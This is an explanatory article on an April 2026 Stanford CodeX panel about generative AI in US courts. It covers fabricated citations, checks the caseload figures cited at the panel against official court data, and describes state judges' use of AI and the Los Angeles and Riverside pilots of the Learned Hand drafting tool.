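# The Stanford CodeX Panel on AI in US Courts, April 2026

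## What was the Stanford panel, and who spoke?

"Beyond Efficiency: Building Reliability into Courtroom Use of Artificial Intelligence" was a one-hour panel discussion at Stanford Law School on 16 April 2026. The speakers were two California judges (one newly retired), a law professor, and the founder of a company that sells artificial intelligence to courts. They discussed what happens when judges and lawyers rely on generative AI, which is software such as ChatGPT or Claude that writes text in answer to a request. By then, American lawyers had repeatedly filed briefs citing cases that do not exist, and two federal judges had withdrawn error-filled decisions that their staff had prepared with AI.

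Stanford Law School's *Agenda* lists the session from 9:40 to 10:40 am in Paul Brest Hall. It was part of what CodeX announced as its thirteenth annual FutureLaw conference. CodeX, the Stanford Center for Legal Informatics, is a joint venture of the law school and the university's computer science department, and the law school dates it to 2005. It works mainly on computational law, the attempt to put legal rules into a form that a computer can apply.

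CodeX favors more technology in the law. It gives its mission as advancing "the frontier of legal technology", and Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s FutureLaw Explores What Comes Next as AI Reshapes the Law* (2026) describes a hackathon earlier the same week at which more than 600 people competed to build legal tools. CodeX also takes the technology's flaws seriously. At the same conference, it gave its annual prize to the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, in part for *Large Legal Fictions*, a paper on how often language models get case law wrong.

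### The four speakers

Yvonne Campos is a judge of the San Diego County Superior Court, a state trial court. Governor Gray Davis appended her in 2003, and she has won re-election four times since. According to Stanford Law School's *Hon. Yvonne Campos*, she was a federal prosecutor, now presides over a criminal department, and often lectures on AI. The Daily Journal's *Yvonne Esperanza Campos* lists her assignment as felony arraignments in Chula Vista, the hearings at which people accused of serious crimes hear the charges and enter a plea. She was the only speaker still deciding cases. She came across as interested in the tools, wary of their mistakes, and very short of time. She based her remarks about other judges on an informal poll of her San Diego colleagues, few of whom answered.

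Erica Yew sat on the Santa Clara County Superior Court from October 2001 until 23 January 2026. Nine days later she became chief executive of the American Leadership Forum Silicon Valley, a nonprofit network of local leaders. According to Stanford Law School's *Erica R. Yew*, she had also chaired California's Commission on Judicial Performance, which disciplines judges, and served on the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts. She was hopeful about fabricated citations but much gloomier about deepfakes, which are video, audio or images made or altered with AI to pass as real.

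Harry Surden is a law professor at the University of Colorado who used to write software at Cisco and Bloomberg. He is also associate director of CodeX (Stanford Law School, *Harry Surden*), so he was speaking at his own centre's conference. In the outline of another talk, Hack the Law's *Improving Reliability in Legal Artificial Intelligence*, he treats unreliability as at least partly an engineering problem. He proposes test suites, "harnesses" (software that controls what goes into and comes out of a model) and having several models check one another's work.

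Shlomo Klapper founded and runs Learned Hand, a company named after a celebrated American appeals judge. He clerked for a federal appeals judge, then worked as a commercial litigator and at the data company Palantir. Above the Law's *Learned Hand’s Shlomo Klapper On Why Courts Are The Next Frontier* describes his product as one that organises case materials, flags "when lawyers bend the truth" and drafts memos and orders for judges. Stanford Law School's *Shlomo Klapper*, a company biography, calls it the "first and only" generative AI platform built for the judiciary and lists the Michigan Supreme Court and the Los Angeles County Superior Court among its users, though the Los Angeles arrangement is a pilot. Klapper stands to gain if courts conclude that they cannot cope without AI or that ChatGPT is inadequate. He may still be right about caseloads, but his figures need checking against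 sources that have no commercial interest.

The panel included no federal judge, although both judicial mishaps on the programme happened in federal courts. It also included no one whose job is to represent people who come to court without a lawyer (self-represented litigants).

### Two court systems

The speakers switched between discussing state and federal courts, and a figure that is accurate for one can be badly wrong for the other.

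Federal courts get their authority from the US Constitution. They hear cases about federal law and the Constitution, along with bankruptcies and disputes between states. Trials take place in 94 district courts, with 13 courts of appeals above them and the Supreme Court at the top. The President nominates federal judges, the Senate confirms them, and they typically serve for life, according to U.S. Courts' *Comparing Federal & State Courts*.

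Each state also has its own courts, which handle most cases involving crime, divorce, custody, contracts, injuries and wills. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Comparing Federal and State Courts* puts the number of state trial courts at about 16,000. California has 58 of them, with 1,755 judgeships, according to the Judicial Council of California's *About the Judicial Branch*. Most state judges serve limited terms, and the Federal Judicial Center's *Differences Between Federal and State Courts* notes that no state follows the federal way of choosing judges or setting their tenure.

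The two systems also differ in staff. A federal district judge normally has law clerks, usually recent law graduates, who research the law and write first drafts. The judge's office and staff are together called chambers. Many state trial judges share a research attorney with colleagues or have none, so for them an AI tool may substitute for help that a federal judge already has.

A trial judge's day depends on the docket, the list of cases set for that day. Campos said hers can have anywhere from one case to 130. A single case is most likely a trial, with witnesses to hear, objections to rule on and a jury to instruct. On a crowded day each case gets a few minutes, enough to take a plea, set a date or grant a postponement. Outside hearings, the judge reads motions, checks the law the lawyers rely on, and issues orders. Often one side drafts a proposed order and the judge signs it, perhaps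 with changes. If the lawyer's draft came from an AI tool and the judge signs it without looking up the citations, any invented case in it becomes part of the court's ruling.

### How a fabricated citation arises

Generative AI writes using a language model, a program that developers have trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues. Given a request, the model calculates how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. This produces text that fits what came before. The model doesn't look anything up unless its developers have given it a way to search.

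Legal citations are poorly suited to this method because their form is so regular. *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954), for example, consists of two parties, a volume number, the abbreviated name of a series of law reports, a page and a year. That citation appears so often in the training text that a model will reproduce it correctly. If a lawyer asks instead for a California decision on a narrow point of landlord law, and the training text held few such cases or none, the model still knows the form and can fill in believable details: two surnames, a volume, "Cal. App.", a recent year. The result may be a case that no court ever decided, with a fluent summary of its supposed holding.

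A model can also cite a real case but attribute to it a sentence the judges never wrote. Both errors count as fabricated citations, and people in the field often call them hallucinations. Neither is unique to America. Solicitors Journal's *AI and the evolving risks to justice* describes a 2025 English case, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, in which a party's submissions contained invented citations and misstated a statute.

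When a model is connected to a database of real decisions, the software first searches the database and then gives the model the text it found along with the question. Legal tools such as Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel usually work this way. General-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot can often search the web, which helps if the search runs and the decision is freely available online. Either kind of search makes a wholly invented case much less likely, but a model can still misread or misquote a real decision, so somebody has to open the case and read it.

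### The questions and the answers

In Stanford Law School's *Beyond Efficiency*, the organisers said the panel would discuss how to tell helpful uses of AI in court from problematic ones. They did not want an argument over whether AI in court is good or bad, and they grouped the questions under four headings.

The organisers asked how judges and clerks can safely use AI for routine drafting, research and heavy dockets, and what went wrong in "the Wingate and Neals cases". Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey are federal district judges who withdrew opinions after litigants pointed out errors, the ABA Journal reported. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists the errors, which included misquoted state law, references to people who had no part in the case, and fake quotations. In letters to the committee's chairman,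 Neals blamed an intern's unauthorised use of ChatGPT, and Wingate said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search product, as a drafting assistant, Fox News reported. Both judges said that the decisions had skipped their chambers' usual review, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors in US court rulings* (2025). Neals now bans AI for research and drafting. In Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), other judges and some law professors said that courts had more to gain by embracing it.

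On the panel, Campos described colleagues who use AI to write orders, summarise testimony and research the law. Saxena (2026) reports in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* that others had given up after the tools produced inaccurate information. Surden said that more than 60 percent of federal judges had used AI at least once. That figure comes from a Northwestern University survey and describes only the judges who answered it. Neither press account of the session reports any comments by the speakers about Wingate or Neals.

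Campos thought judges already had the sanctions (penalties for misconduct in a case, such as a fine or dismissal) they need to deal with AI errors in briefs, but she weighs the pros and cons before using them. In the Daily Journal's *Judges are using AI to manage caseloads* (2026), she admits that she has never sanctioned a lawyer, "although I could have a number of times." Yew expected invented citations to become rarer as tools grow more specialised. Neither report includes an answer on whether the opposing lawyers, the party that filed the brief, or the court should pay for the hours the opposing lawyers spend chasing down false citations.

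The organisers asked whether AI-assisted legal services can "genuinely expand" access to the courts. Yew thought this work was already under way, and pointed to a chatbot in Florida that guides self-represented litigants through court filings in several languages. Klapper said that people will bring more cases if legal help gets cheaper, which could disappoint anyone hoping AI will shorten the queue.

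The **transparency and accountability** heading covered good practice in using AI and concerns about what happens to the public record when dockets are altered or judges replace faulty orders with "corrected" ones. Yew listed guidance from California's Judicial Council, the State Bar and the American Bar Association, and said it had arrived faster than the infrastructure to support it. Campos reported that most of the judges she polled did not want to discuss their use of AI at all. Neither press account mentions corrected orders.

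The speakers also discussed AI-generated evidence, which the published questions did not cover. Yew warned that deepfakes will become so good that a human check on them is "almost going to be worthless", and she wanted courts to have university experts on call.

### The record of the session

Two reporters wrote about the panel within days. Akul Saxena's article appeared the same day in Broadband Breakfast, an outlet that covers broadband and internet policy. It covers all four speakers but only paraphrases them. Jack Needham's report followed on 20 April in the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper. Needham quotes the two judges, Campos and Yew, at length, mentions Klapper only to introduce him, and leaves out Surden. The judges' words are therefore fairly reliable, but nearly everything in print from Surden and Klapper, including most of the striking statistics, comes from Saxena's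 paraphrase.

Stanford's pages are reliable on the panel's time, place and speakers. They are weak evidence of what anyone said, because the organisers wrote the programme beforehand and Stanford Law School gave the panel only one sentence in its write-up of the week. Stanford posted a recording on 28 April, after both articles had come out.

The press accounts contain errors, including wrong case names, outcomes and statistics. It isn't always clear whether the speaker or the reporter made the mistake. On those points, a court's opinion or an official table is better evidence than a journalist's summary of what a panellist remembered.

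## How heavy are the caseloads the panel described?

The speakers gave workload as a main reason that judges turn to AI, and the press accounts include four figures to support this. The first, more than 100 cases on some mornings, is believable. The second, that three-quarters of litigants have no lawyer, probably describes cases rather than people. The third, that eight in ten state hearings are delayed, is about four times too high. The fourth, a 346 percent rise in federal filings, measures something other than filings. Many judges are overstretched, but there is better evidence for that than these figures.

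### A hundred cases in a morning

Campos's upper figure of 130 cases in a day comes from the Daily Journal, and Saxena reports that panellists described more than 100 on some mornings. A judge who hears 100 cases in three hours has 108 seconds for each, and one who hears 130 in six hours has two minutes and 46 seconds. Neither calculation includes breaks or the time a deputy takes to bring someone up from the cells.

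These averages are less alarming given that Campos handles felony arraignments. At each one, the judge makes sure that the defendant knows the charges and has a lawyer, takes a plea (usually "not guilty" at this stage), decides whether the defendant stays in custody, and sets the next date. Nobody testifies, defence lawyers commonly waive the reading of the charges, and the two sides have often agreed on the next date before the judge calls the case. Two minutes may be enough if they agree on everything, but an argument about bail can take ten or fifteen, which leaves less time for the other cases on the list. Though routine for the judge, these short hearings can determine whether a defendant goes home that night.

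Campos's busiest days are also far from typical. In a survey of 223 judges and court staff for Thomson Reuters Institute's *State of the Courts Report 2024* (2024), the judges averaged 55 hearings a week, and only 15 percent had more than 100, a number Campos can reach before lunch. Her phrase for state trial courts, "the ERs of the legal profession", suits an arraignment court better than other courtrooms because an arraignment court can't choose who comes in or when.

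### Civil judges and the state caseload

In a civil department, the strain comes from reading. Karin Schwartz, a California trial judge, asked courts similar in size to hers about their caseloads and supplemented the answers with a few requests for administrative records. In *Beyond chatbots*, Schwartz (2026) writes that civil judges who keep a case from filing to trial may have close to 1,000 cases each, or more. She has about 890 "unlimited" civil cases, the class for larger claims, and 40 smaller ones. She shares one research attorney with two other assignments. She estimates that a federal district judge may have about 350 cases and several law clerks.

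If Schwartz worked 1,800 hours a year and spent them all on her 930 cases, each case would get a little under two hours a year. A federal judge with 350 cases and the same hours could give each about five. These figures exclude clerks' time. Many civil cases settle before a judge reads much, so contested cases get more than the average. Schwartz's survey is informal, and she wrote it up in an article calling for more judges and staff, but a modest error would not close the gap she describes.

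State courts together handle about 100 million cases a year, according to a National Center for State Courts estimate cited in Arbel's *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (2025). State caseloads fell 27 percent between 2012 and 2024, according to the center's data in Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026). They have risen since the pandemic but remain below their pre-pandemic level.

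That seems at odds with how advocates of court AI often talk. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, wrote three days before the panel that the judges she knows carry caseloads "unimaginable a generation ago" (McCormack (2026), in *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it*). She may be right about those judges. A national total counts murder trials and minor matters together, so a fall in traffic tickets, for example, would lower it substantially without reducing a felony judge's caseload. But the total doesn't support the idea that state courts in general are receiving more cases than ever.

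Court staff report rising caseloads in the short run and too few people to handle them. In the survey the Institute published in August 2026, half the respondents said that caseloads had grown over the previous 24 months, and only 10 percent said they had shrunk. This is consistent with the long decline, since the question covered only the recent upswing. More than half also said that the issues had become more complex. About a quarter of respondents saw backlogs grow, and about a quarter saw them fall.

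In the 2026 survey, 59 percent of respondents had experienced staff shortages in the past year, down from 68 percent in Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations and Technology* (2025). The drop could easily be chance, because the 2026 survey had only 116 respondents, compared with 443 the year before. Of the 2026 respondents who had experienced shortages, 72 percent expected to be short of clerks and clerk staff in the next year. In the 2025 survey, nearly half of respondents said they didn't have enough time to do everything they wanted to in their jobs, including 45 percent of judges and law clerks and 57 percent of administrators.

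Thomson Reuters sells software to courts, including CoCounsel, so it stands to gain when courts feel overwhelmed. Its questionnaires also record impressions rather than counts. Still, the Institute published the 27 percent fall in the same report as the complaints, which suggests the report is more than marketing.

### Three-quarters without a lawyer

Saxena reports that the panel said three-quarters of litigants appear without a lawyer, but names no speaker or source. The figure is close to one in a 2015 National Center for State Courts study, which found that at least one side lacked a lawyer in about three-quarters of the civil cases it examined in ten urban counties. If the panel's figure came from that study, someone changed a share of cases into a share of litigants.

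The share of cases in which someone lacks a lawyer can be much larger than the share of litigants who lack one. If exactly one party lacks a lawyer in 76 of 100 two-party lawsuits, and both parties have lawyers in the rest, then 76 of the 200 litigants, or 38 percent, are unrepresented. The share of litigants reaches three-quarters only if both sides lack lawyers in most of those 76 cases, which happens often in divorce and custody disputes but seldom in debt or eviction cases.

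The problem in those last two kinds of case is that a bank, credit card company or corporate landlord, "always with a lawyer", typically sues an individual who has none, as a speaker explains in Stanford Law School's *Leveraging Technology to Improve Access to LA Courts*. Many of these cases, in some places most, end in a default judgment, where the plaintiff wins because the defendant never responded. So many people in the "no lawyer" column never reached a courtroom. A judge doesn't have to guide them through a hearing, but someone should still check the plaintiff's papers.

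The figure also can't describe Campos's own courtroom, because people facing felony charges have a constitutional right to a lawyer, and the court appoints one if they can't pay. The 100-case mornings and the people without lawyers are mostly in different courts, but Saxena mentions them in the same sentence, so a reader could easily picture a judge with 108 seconds for each of a hundred unrepresented people.

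### Eight in ten hearings

Klapper said, in Saxena's paraphrase, that eight of ten state court hearings are delayed. The figure probably comes from a November 2022 Thomson Reuters survey of 201 judges and court professionals. The ABA Journal's *US court system is facing perfect storm of delays* (2023) reports that 79 percent of respondents who took part in hearings every week said delays of more than 15 minutes had affected them.

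That is a percentage of people. *Digital transformation critical to the future of the U.S. justice system*, a 2023 Thomson Reuters press release on the same survey, put the share of hearings that start late at almost 20%. Nearly everyone who runs hearings sees some start late, even though most start on time.

Later editions of the survey reported similar delays. In the 2023 survey, an average of 19 percent of hearings ran more than 15 minutes behind. It gave the 2022 average as 17 percent, slightly lower than the figure in the press release. In 2025, 77 percent of respondents experienced such delays in a typical week, but only four in ten said the delays affected more than a tenth of hearings.

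Here, too, "delayed" means starting late, not waiting months because of a backlog. The usual cause is a failure to appear. In the Thomson Reuters Institute's 2023 survey, 63 percent of respondents named failures to appear in person as a primary cause, 39 percent named failures to appear online, and 7 percent named case backlog. Klapper's software would do little to help defendants get to court.

### The 346 percent

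Saxena's account of the panel overstates the growth in federal filings. It paraphrases Klapper as saying that filings had grown by 346 percent since 2004 and that the number of judges had not kept pace. According to U.S. Courts' *Courts Need More Judgeships, Judge Tells Congress* (2025), that was the growth in civil cases pending for more than three years, which rose from 18,280 on 31 March 2004 to 81,617 on 31 March 2024. District court filings had grown by 30 percent since 1990. The two percentages appear a paragraph apart in the article, so either Klapper or Saxena could easily have confused them.

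Filings are the new cases a court receives in a year. Pending cases are the ones still open on a given day. The number of old pending cases can multiply while filings barely change, if one kind of case stalls.

When people in many districts sue over the same product, a panel of federal judges can send all their lawsuits to one judge, who handles everything up to trial. This is called multidistrict litigation. Each lawsuit still counts as a separate case, but the whole group tends to move or stall together, so thousands of cases can pass the three-year mark at about the same time.

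U.S. Courts' *March 2025 Civil Justice Reform Act* (2025), one of the reports that a 1990 law requires every six months, lists 89,136 three-year-old cases. Courts give a reason for each delay, and they gave multidistrict litigation for 78,627 of those cases, or 88 percent, leaving 10,509 others. The total had risen by 70,856 since 2004. Even on the unrealistic assumption that every old case in 2004 was part of multidistrict litigation, other cases could account for no more than 15 percent of the rise. If multidistrict litigation made up two-fifths or less of the 2004 total, the number of other cases has fallen.

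The courts gave "heavy criminal and civil caseload" as a reason in just 1,239 of the 89,136.

Geography tells the same story. On 30 September 2025 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, had 52,952 of the country's 86,778 three-year-old cases, according to U.S. Courts' *CJRA Table 4* (2025). That works out at 296 per judge, against 1.1 in the Eleventh Circuit. Six months later the national total had slipped to 85,476, and U.S. Courts' *CJRA Appendix A* (2026), which lists every judge by name, makes it possible to see where they were:

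| Civil cases pending over three years, 31 March 2026 | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Michael Shipp, New Jersey | 35,696 | 42% |
| Judge Claire Cecchi, New Jersey | 11,396 | 13% |
| Rest of New Jersey | 3,518 | 4% |
| Rest of the Third Circuit | 2,050 | 2% |
| Rest of the country | 32,816 | 38% |

Two judges had more than half. Shipp oversees the Johnson & Johnson talcum powder lawsuits, which drove most of the Third Circuit's growth in the March 2025 report. Julien Neals, the New Jersey judge who withdrew an error-filled opinion in 2025, had 36.

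A ruling on whether an expert may testify that talc causes cancer can apply to thousands of cases at once, so Shipp doesn't have a thousand times the work of a colleague with 36 cases. Mass litigation still takes work, and its plaintiffs have waited as long as anyone else. Such litigation was already distorting caseload counts at the end of 2020, when one Florida judge, Margaret Catharine Rodgers, had 219,337 of the 531,164 civil cases pending in the federal district courts, according to TRAC's *Multidistrict Litigation Drives Large Numbers of Cases Handled by Federal Civil Judges*.

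U.S. Courts' *Table 4.11* lists 122,733 civil cases aged three years or more on 30 September 2025, which is 35,955 more than the series above shows for the same day. Neither table includes an explanation for the gap. It may exist because the six-monthly reports use their own standard definition of a "pending" case, but this is a guess. The two series also differed at the start, with 18,280 cases in one in March 2004 and 39,600 in the other in September 2005.

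Whichever series is better, the second weakens the picture of steady deterioration over two decades. Its count fell from 39,600 in 2005 to 34,377 in 2015, rose to 53,600 in 2020, and then more than doubled by 2025. It grew 210 percent over the whole period, which is large but well below 346 percent. Pending civil cases of every age rose 63 percent over the same twenty years.

### Filings and new judgeships

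Federal judges have a decent case for more help even without the 346 percent figure. The number of authorised district judgeships has grown by only four percent since 1991, while filings have grown by 30 percent since 1990, so each judgeship now has about a quarter more filings. The district courts received 303,563 civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, up four percent, according to the Chief Justice's year-end report, which CPR's *MDL Cases Soar* quotes. In this instance, a mass lawsuit hid some of the growth. New cases in the litigation over military earplugs dropped from 23,624 to 15, while all other civil filings rose 14 percent.

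*The Need for Additional Judgeships* (U.S. Courts, 2024) reports that civil cases took a little over two years on average to get from filing to trial, and often three or four years in the most overworked courts. Courts cite heavy caseload far more often to explain slow motions than old cases. In March 2025, they gave it as the reason for 2,673 of the 9,645 motions that had waited more than six months, more than any other reason. But even the slow motions are concentrated among certain judges. A year later, one visiting judge in Puerto Rico had 1,728 of the 9,593 outstanding.

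In 2023 the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body, asked Congress for 66 more district judgeships and two more on the courts of appeals. It also asked Congress to make seven temporary district judgeships permanent and extend two others by five years. Congress passed the JUDGES Act, which would have met many of these requests, but President Biden vetoed it in December 2024. On 25 February 2025 Judge Timothy Tymkovich of the Tenth Circuit, testifying for the Conference, told a House subcommittee that the courts still needed the judges. He warned that some people may already be avoiding federal court because they lack the money or time to wait.

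New judges would help with the motions and trial dates but would do little about the talc lawsuits, because those are deliberately assigned to one judge, Shipp, and would stay with him.

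## How are state judges using AI?

Many state judges use AI on their own initiative, mostly for drafting and legal research, but few state courts have made it part of their routine work. The evidence about individual judges is limited because it comes from small surveys and from what judges are willing to tell each other. More is known about one product, Learned Hand, which two large California courts began testing in early 2026. Panellist Shlomo Klapper's company makes it.

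### Campos's poll in San Diego

Before the panel, Yvonne Campos asked her colleagues on the San Diego bench how they used AI. She estimated that 10 to 12 percent replied, or about 14 to 16 people out of 135 judges and one commissioner (a court officer who does some of a judge's work).

According to the Daily Journal, state judges were starting to use CoCounsel or Copilot, which they had because the court already used Microsoft's office software. They used these tools to write orders, summarise testimony and research the law. Some used Claude to check the arithmetic in child support orders. Others used Gemini or GPT for quick legal research because CoCounsel took ten minutes to answer.

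California sets child support by a formula that depends mainly on the parents' incomes and the time each spends with the child. Asking Claude to check the calculation is one of the safer uses, because the judge already has a figure to compare with the answer, and someone can recheck if the two differ. A wrong input, such as a parent's missing overtime pay, is more likely than an arithmetic mistake, and Claude can't catch it without the pay records.

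Quick legal research is riskier. A public chatbot may not search any case database, so the judges with the least time may be picking the tools most likely to give them a fabricated citation. They have reason to want the speed, since ten minutes is enough for five or six hearings at the pace of Campos's busiest mornings. But looking up every case in the chatbot's answer uses up much of the time saved, and a judge who skips that step risks relying on a fabricated case. Neither press account covers whether the San Diego judges checked the cases they were given.

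Some respondents gave up on AI after getting inaccurate answers, and others worried about privacy. Campos said that her colleagues "very much want to own their own prompts", which makes sense because a judge's prompts can reveal, days before she rules, which argument she finds weak. Pasting a sealed record into a public chatbot would be worse, because the secrets in it belong to the litigants.

The poll is good evidence that some judges in one large county use AI for work that decides cases, since judges have little reason to invent that. But the poll can't show how common the practice is. If 15 people answered and all 15 use AI, the share of the whole bench that uses it could be anything from 11 percent, if nobody else does, to 100 percent. The press accounts also don't break down the answers, so the "some" who check sums with Claude could be two people or ten.

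Non-response bias (the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't) could have pushed the result in either direction. Judges who like the tools may have been more likely to reply, but those who use a public chatbot without permission had a good reason not to. Saxena describes most of the bench as unwilling to discuss AI. If Campos inferred that from their failure to reply, she may have been wrong, because judges with 100 cases in a morning may simply have been too busy to answer a survey.

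### Two surveys of state courts

The Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that supports state courts, surveyed those courts in March and April 2025. Of the 443 respondents, 17 percent said their court used generative AI, and another 17 percent said it planned to within a year, according to LawNext. Seventy percent said their court did not allow employees to use AI tools for court business, and 75 percent said it had not provided AI training.

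In the Thomson Reuters Institute's August 2026 survey, just over 10 percent of the 116 respondents said their court had integrated AI tools into its operations or workflows. Another 17 percent said their court planned to do so in the next 12 months, and more than 70 percent said their court had no such plans.

The drop from 17 percent to 10 percent isn't evidence of a trend, because the question changed. If a few judges at a court had CoCounsel accounts, a respondent in 2025 could fairly say that the court was using generative AI. A year later, the same respondent might well say that the court had not integrated AI into its workflows. The newer question is broader in one way, though, since it covers AI tools in general and not just generative AI.

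By contrast, an "overwhelming majority" of the 2026 respondents said they used AI in their work in some way, mostly through public products such as ChatGPT. Drafting and editing were the most common uses. About half of the judges and law clerks used AI for legal research, and 24 percent used it for other research. One judge who had lost a clerk to a funding problem now used a combination of AI tools to transcribe hearings and do legal analysis.

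Individuals seem to have taken up AI faster than their courts have introduced training and policies for it. Only 39 percent of respondents said their court provided AI training, and 11 percent said it was compulsory for their role. About half said their court had an AI policy, a set of guiding principles or a governance committee. About a third described themselves as not at all knowledgeable about AI, and some of them presumably use it.

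These numbers are rough, especially for judges. If a third of the 116 respondents were judges or law clerks, "about half" would mean roughly 20 people out of 39, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way. That margin assumes a random sample, but people interested in technology may be more likely to complete an online questionnaire about it. Warren (2025), writing for the Institute about the earlier survey, warned that courts slow to adopt AI could be missing a chance to reduce their backlogs. Thomson Reuters sells court software, so it has a commercial interest in courts believing this.

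California has firmer evidence of what courts themselves have adopted. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom, sent public records requests to the state's superior courts, and 51 had responded when it published its findings in May 2026. About a dozen of these, a little under a quarter, said they were using AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft, according to LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, which republished the investigation. The responses may miss judges' own use of ChatGPT, since a court's administrators may not know about it. Individual use may be just as common among federal judges. Over 60 percent of the 112 who answered the survey in Northwestern University's *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026) had used an AI tool.

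### Thirteen early adopters

For the National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI*, researchers working with the center held anonymous, hour-long interviews with 13 judges in October and November 2025. The judges came from ten states and included trial judges, appeals judges and chief justices. Some were federal judges, so the study is not only about state courts.

Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that all 13 judges interviewed used generative AI. The researchers had picked them as early adopters, so the interviews are useful for learning what enthusiasts do with AI but can't show how many judges are enthusiasts.

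The judges benefited most from AI in administrative work, such as planning legal education events and drafting speeches. Some also used it to summarise long filings or draft written work. Other benefits the Center lists include revising drafts for readability and writing public summaries of rulings. All the judges agreed that they must remain "the deciders".

A mistake in many of these tasks does little damage. An invented fact in a speech embarrasses the judge, but a litigant can lose a lawsuit because of an invented case in an order. Going by Campos's summary, the San Diego judges seem to have chosen their tools more by how long each one took than by how much damage a mistake could do.

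Nearly all the interviewed judges worried about hallucinated cases. They also asked which documents are safe to upload, and whether to use a free public product or a closed private one. Some feared that young lawyers who rely on AI will never get the training older lawyers had.

Amy Cyphert, who co-wrote the study, said in WVU Today's *WVU legal expert finds judges cautiously adopting AI while guarding human authority* (2026) that the judges "are thoughtful, deliberate and are taking this very seriously". That may well be true of these 13, who each spent an hour discussing the subject, but judges who use AI carelessly are less likely to volunteer. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Beyond the Anecdotes* describes this kind of research as "limited in scope". Cyphert said the judges wanted practical guidance on using the tools well and spotting problems, but the survey figures on training suggest that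 most courts have yet to offer much.

### How Learned Hand works

Learned Hand's designers built it around motions, which are requests for a judge to rule on something, whereas a judge using a chatbot has to decide what to paste in and what to ask. The software covers motions for summary judgment, in which one side asks to win without a trial because no important fact is in dispute, and demurrers, in which the defendant argues that the lawsuit would fail even if every fact in the complaint were true. It also covers motions to compel, which usually demand evidence that the other side has held back, and requests to approve class-action settlements.

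Legaltech Hub's *Learned Hand AI*, an entry in a directory of legal software, describes the process:

1. A judge or staff member uploads the case papers, or the software takes them from the court's case management system.
2. The software extracts the relevant facts, identifies what the parties disagree about and organises their arguments.
3. It analyses the motion under the legal standard for that type of motion in that court. On a demurrer, it should take the complaint's facts as true. On summary judgment, it should look at the evidence for them.
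4. It checks the citations in the parties' filings and in its own text. It looks at whether each case exists, whether the page reference is right and whether the case supports the point.
5. It drafts a research memo, a proposed order or an analysis of one issue, which the user can question, edit or export to Word.

The software can also use samples of a judge's writing to shape a draft, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), a summary of a Los Angeles Times report.

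The AI tools that courts buy use language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the companies behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Courts pay mostly for the software around those models.

When it announced the Los Angeles pilot, Learned Hand said that all outputs link to the source material in the case file and that the platform makes several verification passes. One check, "Deep Verify", compares every sentence of a draft order with the sources it cites. If a draft says that a tenant stopped paying rent in March, for example, the judge can click on the sentence to see the ledger it came from instead of searching through hundreds of pages.

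But a link only helps someone check what is in the draft. If the software leaves out a letter in which the landlord agreed to a rent holiday, every sentence could pass the check and the ruling could still be wrong. Someone would have to read the file to notice the omission, and much of the product's appeal is that judges can read less of the file.

Judges and lawyers make the last checks on the AI's work. Los Angeles requires judges to review and edit any AI draft before it becomes a tentative ruling, a preliminary decision that California judges often release before a hearing. The lawyers can then argue against it. They know the file well, and the losing side has a strong reason to bring up the missing letter.

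Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County district attorney, doubts that review is enough. He worries that a judge who sees a proposed answer before forming a view will drift towards it. A Los Angeles judge outside the pilot, speaking anonymously, said that the AI's answer becomes a "reference point" even for a judge who rejects it. The court's spokesman, Rob Oftring Jr., replied that research attorneys and law clerks have long helped judges with research, analysis and drafting.

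Oftring's answer is fair, and Hochman himself says that a clerk's draft has the same effect. If the objection is sound, it applies to a lot of ordinary judging. But a clerk's odd reading of landlord law affects the rulings of one judge, while the same reading from an AI tool could affect every court that buys it. Learned Hand already sells to trial courts in ten states.

### The Los Angeles and Riverside pilots

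The two California pilots differ a good deal in size and purpose:

| | Los Angeles County | Riverside County |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | About $314,000 | $10,000 |
| Users | About six civil judges and their research attorneys | Seven civil and probate attorneys |
| Main uses | Research, summaries of motions, help with tentative rulings | Research memos for judges |
| Drafts tentative rulings | Yes | No |

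Los Angeles has the largest trial court in the country, with nearly 600 judicial officers and about 1.2 million new cases a year. Only about one in a hundred of its judges is taking part in the pilot, which began in February 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool to help judges* (2026), and should run into early 2027. Riverside signed its agreement in February 2026 as well. Its chief executive, Jason Galkin, said that staff were "kicking the tires on the product" to see whether it helped them.

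It is unclear whether the Los Angeles judges are using the tool on live cases. David Slayton, the court's executive officer, told CalMatters that judges and their attorneys mainly use it for research, summaries and help with tentative rulings, which sounds like everyday work. But a court spokesperson said that testing involves only motions that judges have already decided, and that the court was "several months, if not years" from implementing such a tool. Both statements could be true if the judges are drafting practice rulings on old motions. However, LAist reports that the contract allows tests on live cases. Both courts refused to say whether plaintiffs knew about tests on their cases, and the courts' policies require disclosure only when AI wrote the entire document.

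Old motions are a sensible place to start because nobody's case is at risk and the court can compare the software's draft with the judge's actual decision. They are less useful for testing Hochman's worry that drafts might sway judges, because a judge who has already ruled on a motion has an opinion about it before seeing the draft. To test that, the court would need to give the same undecided motion to several judges, some with a draft and some without.

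### Possible use in criminal cases

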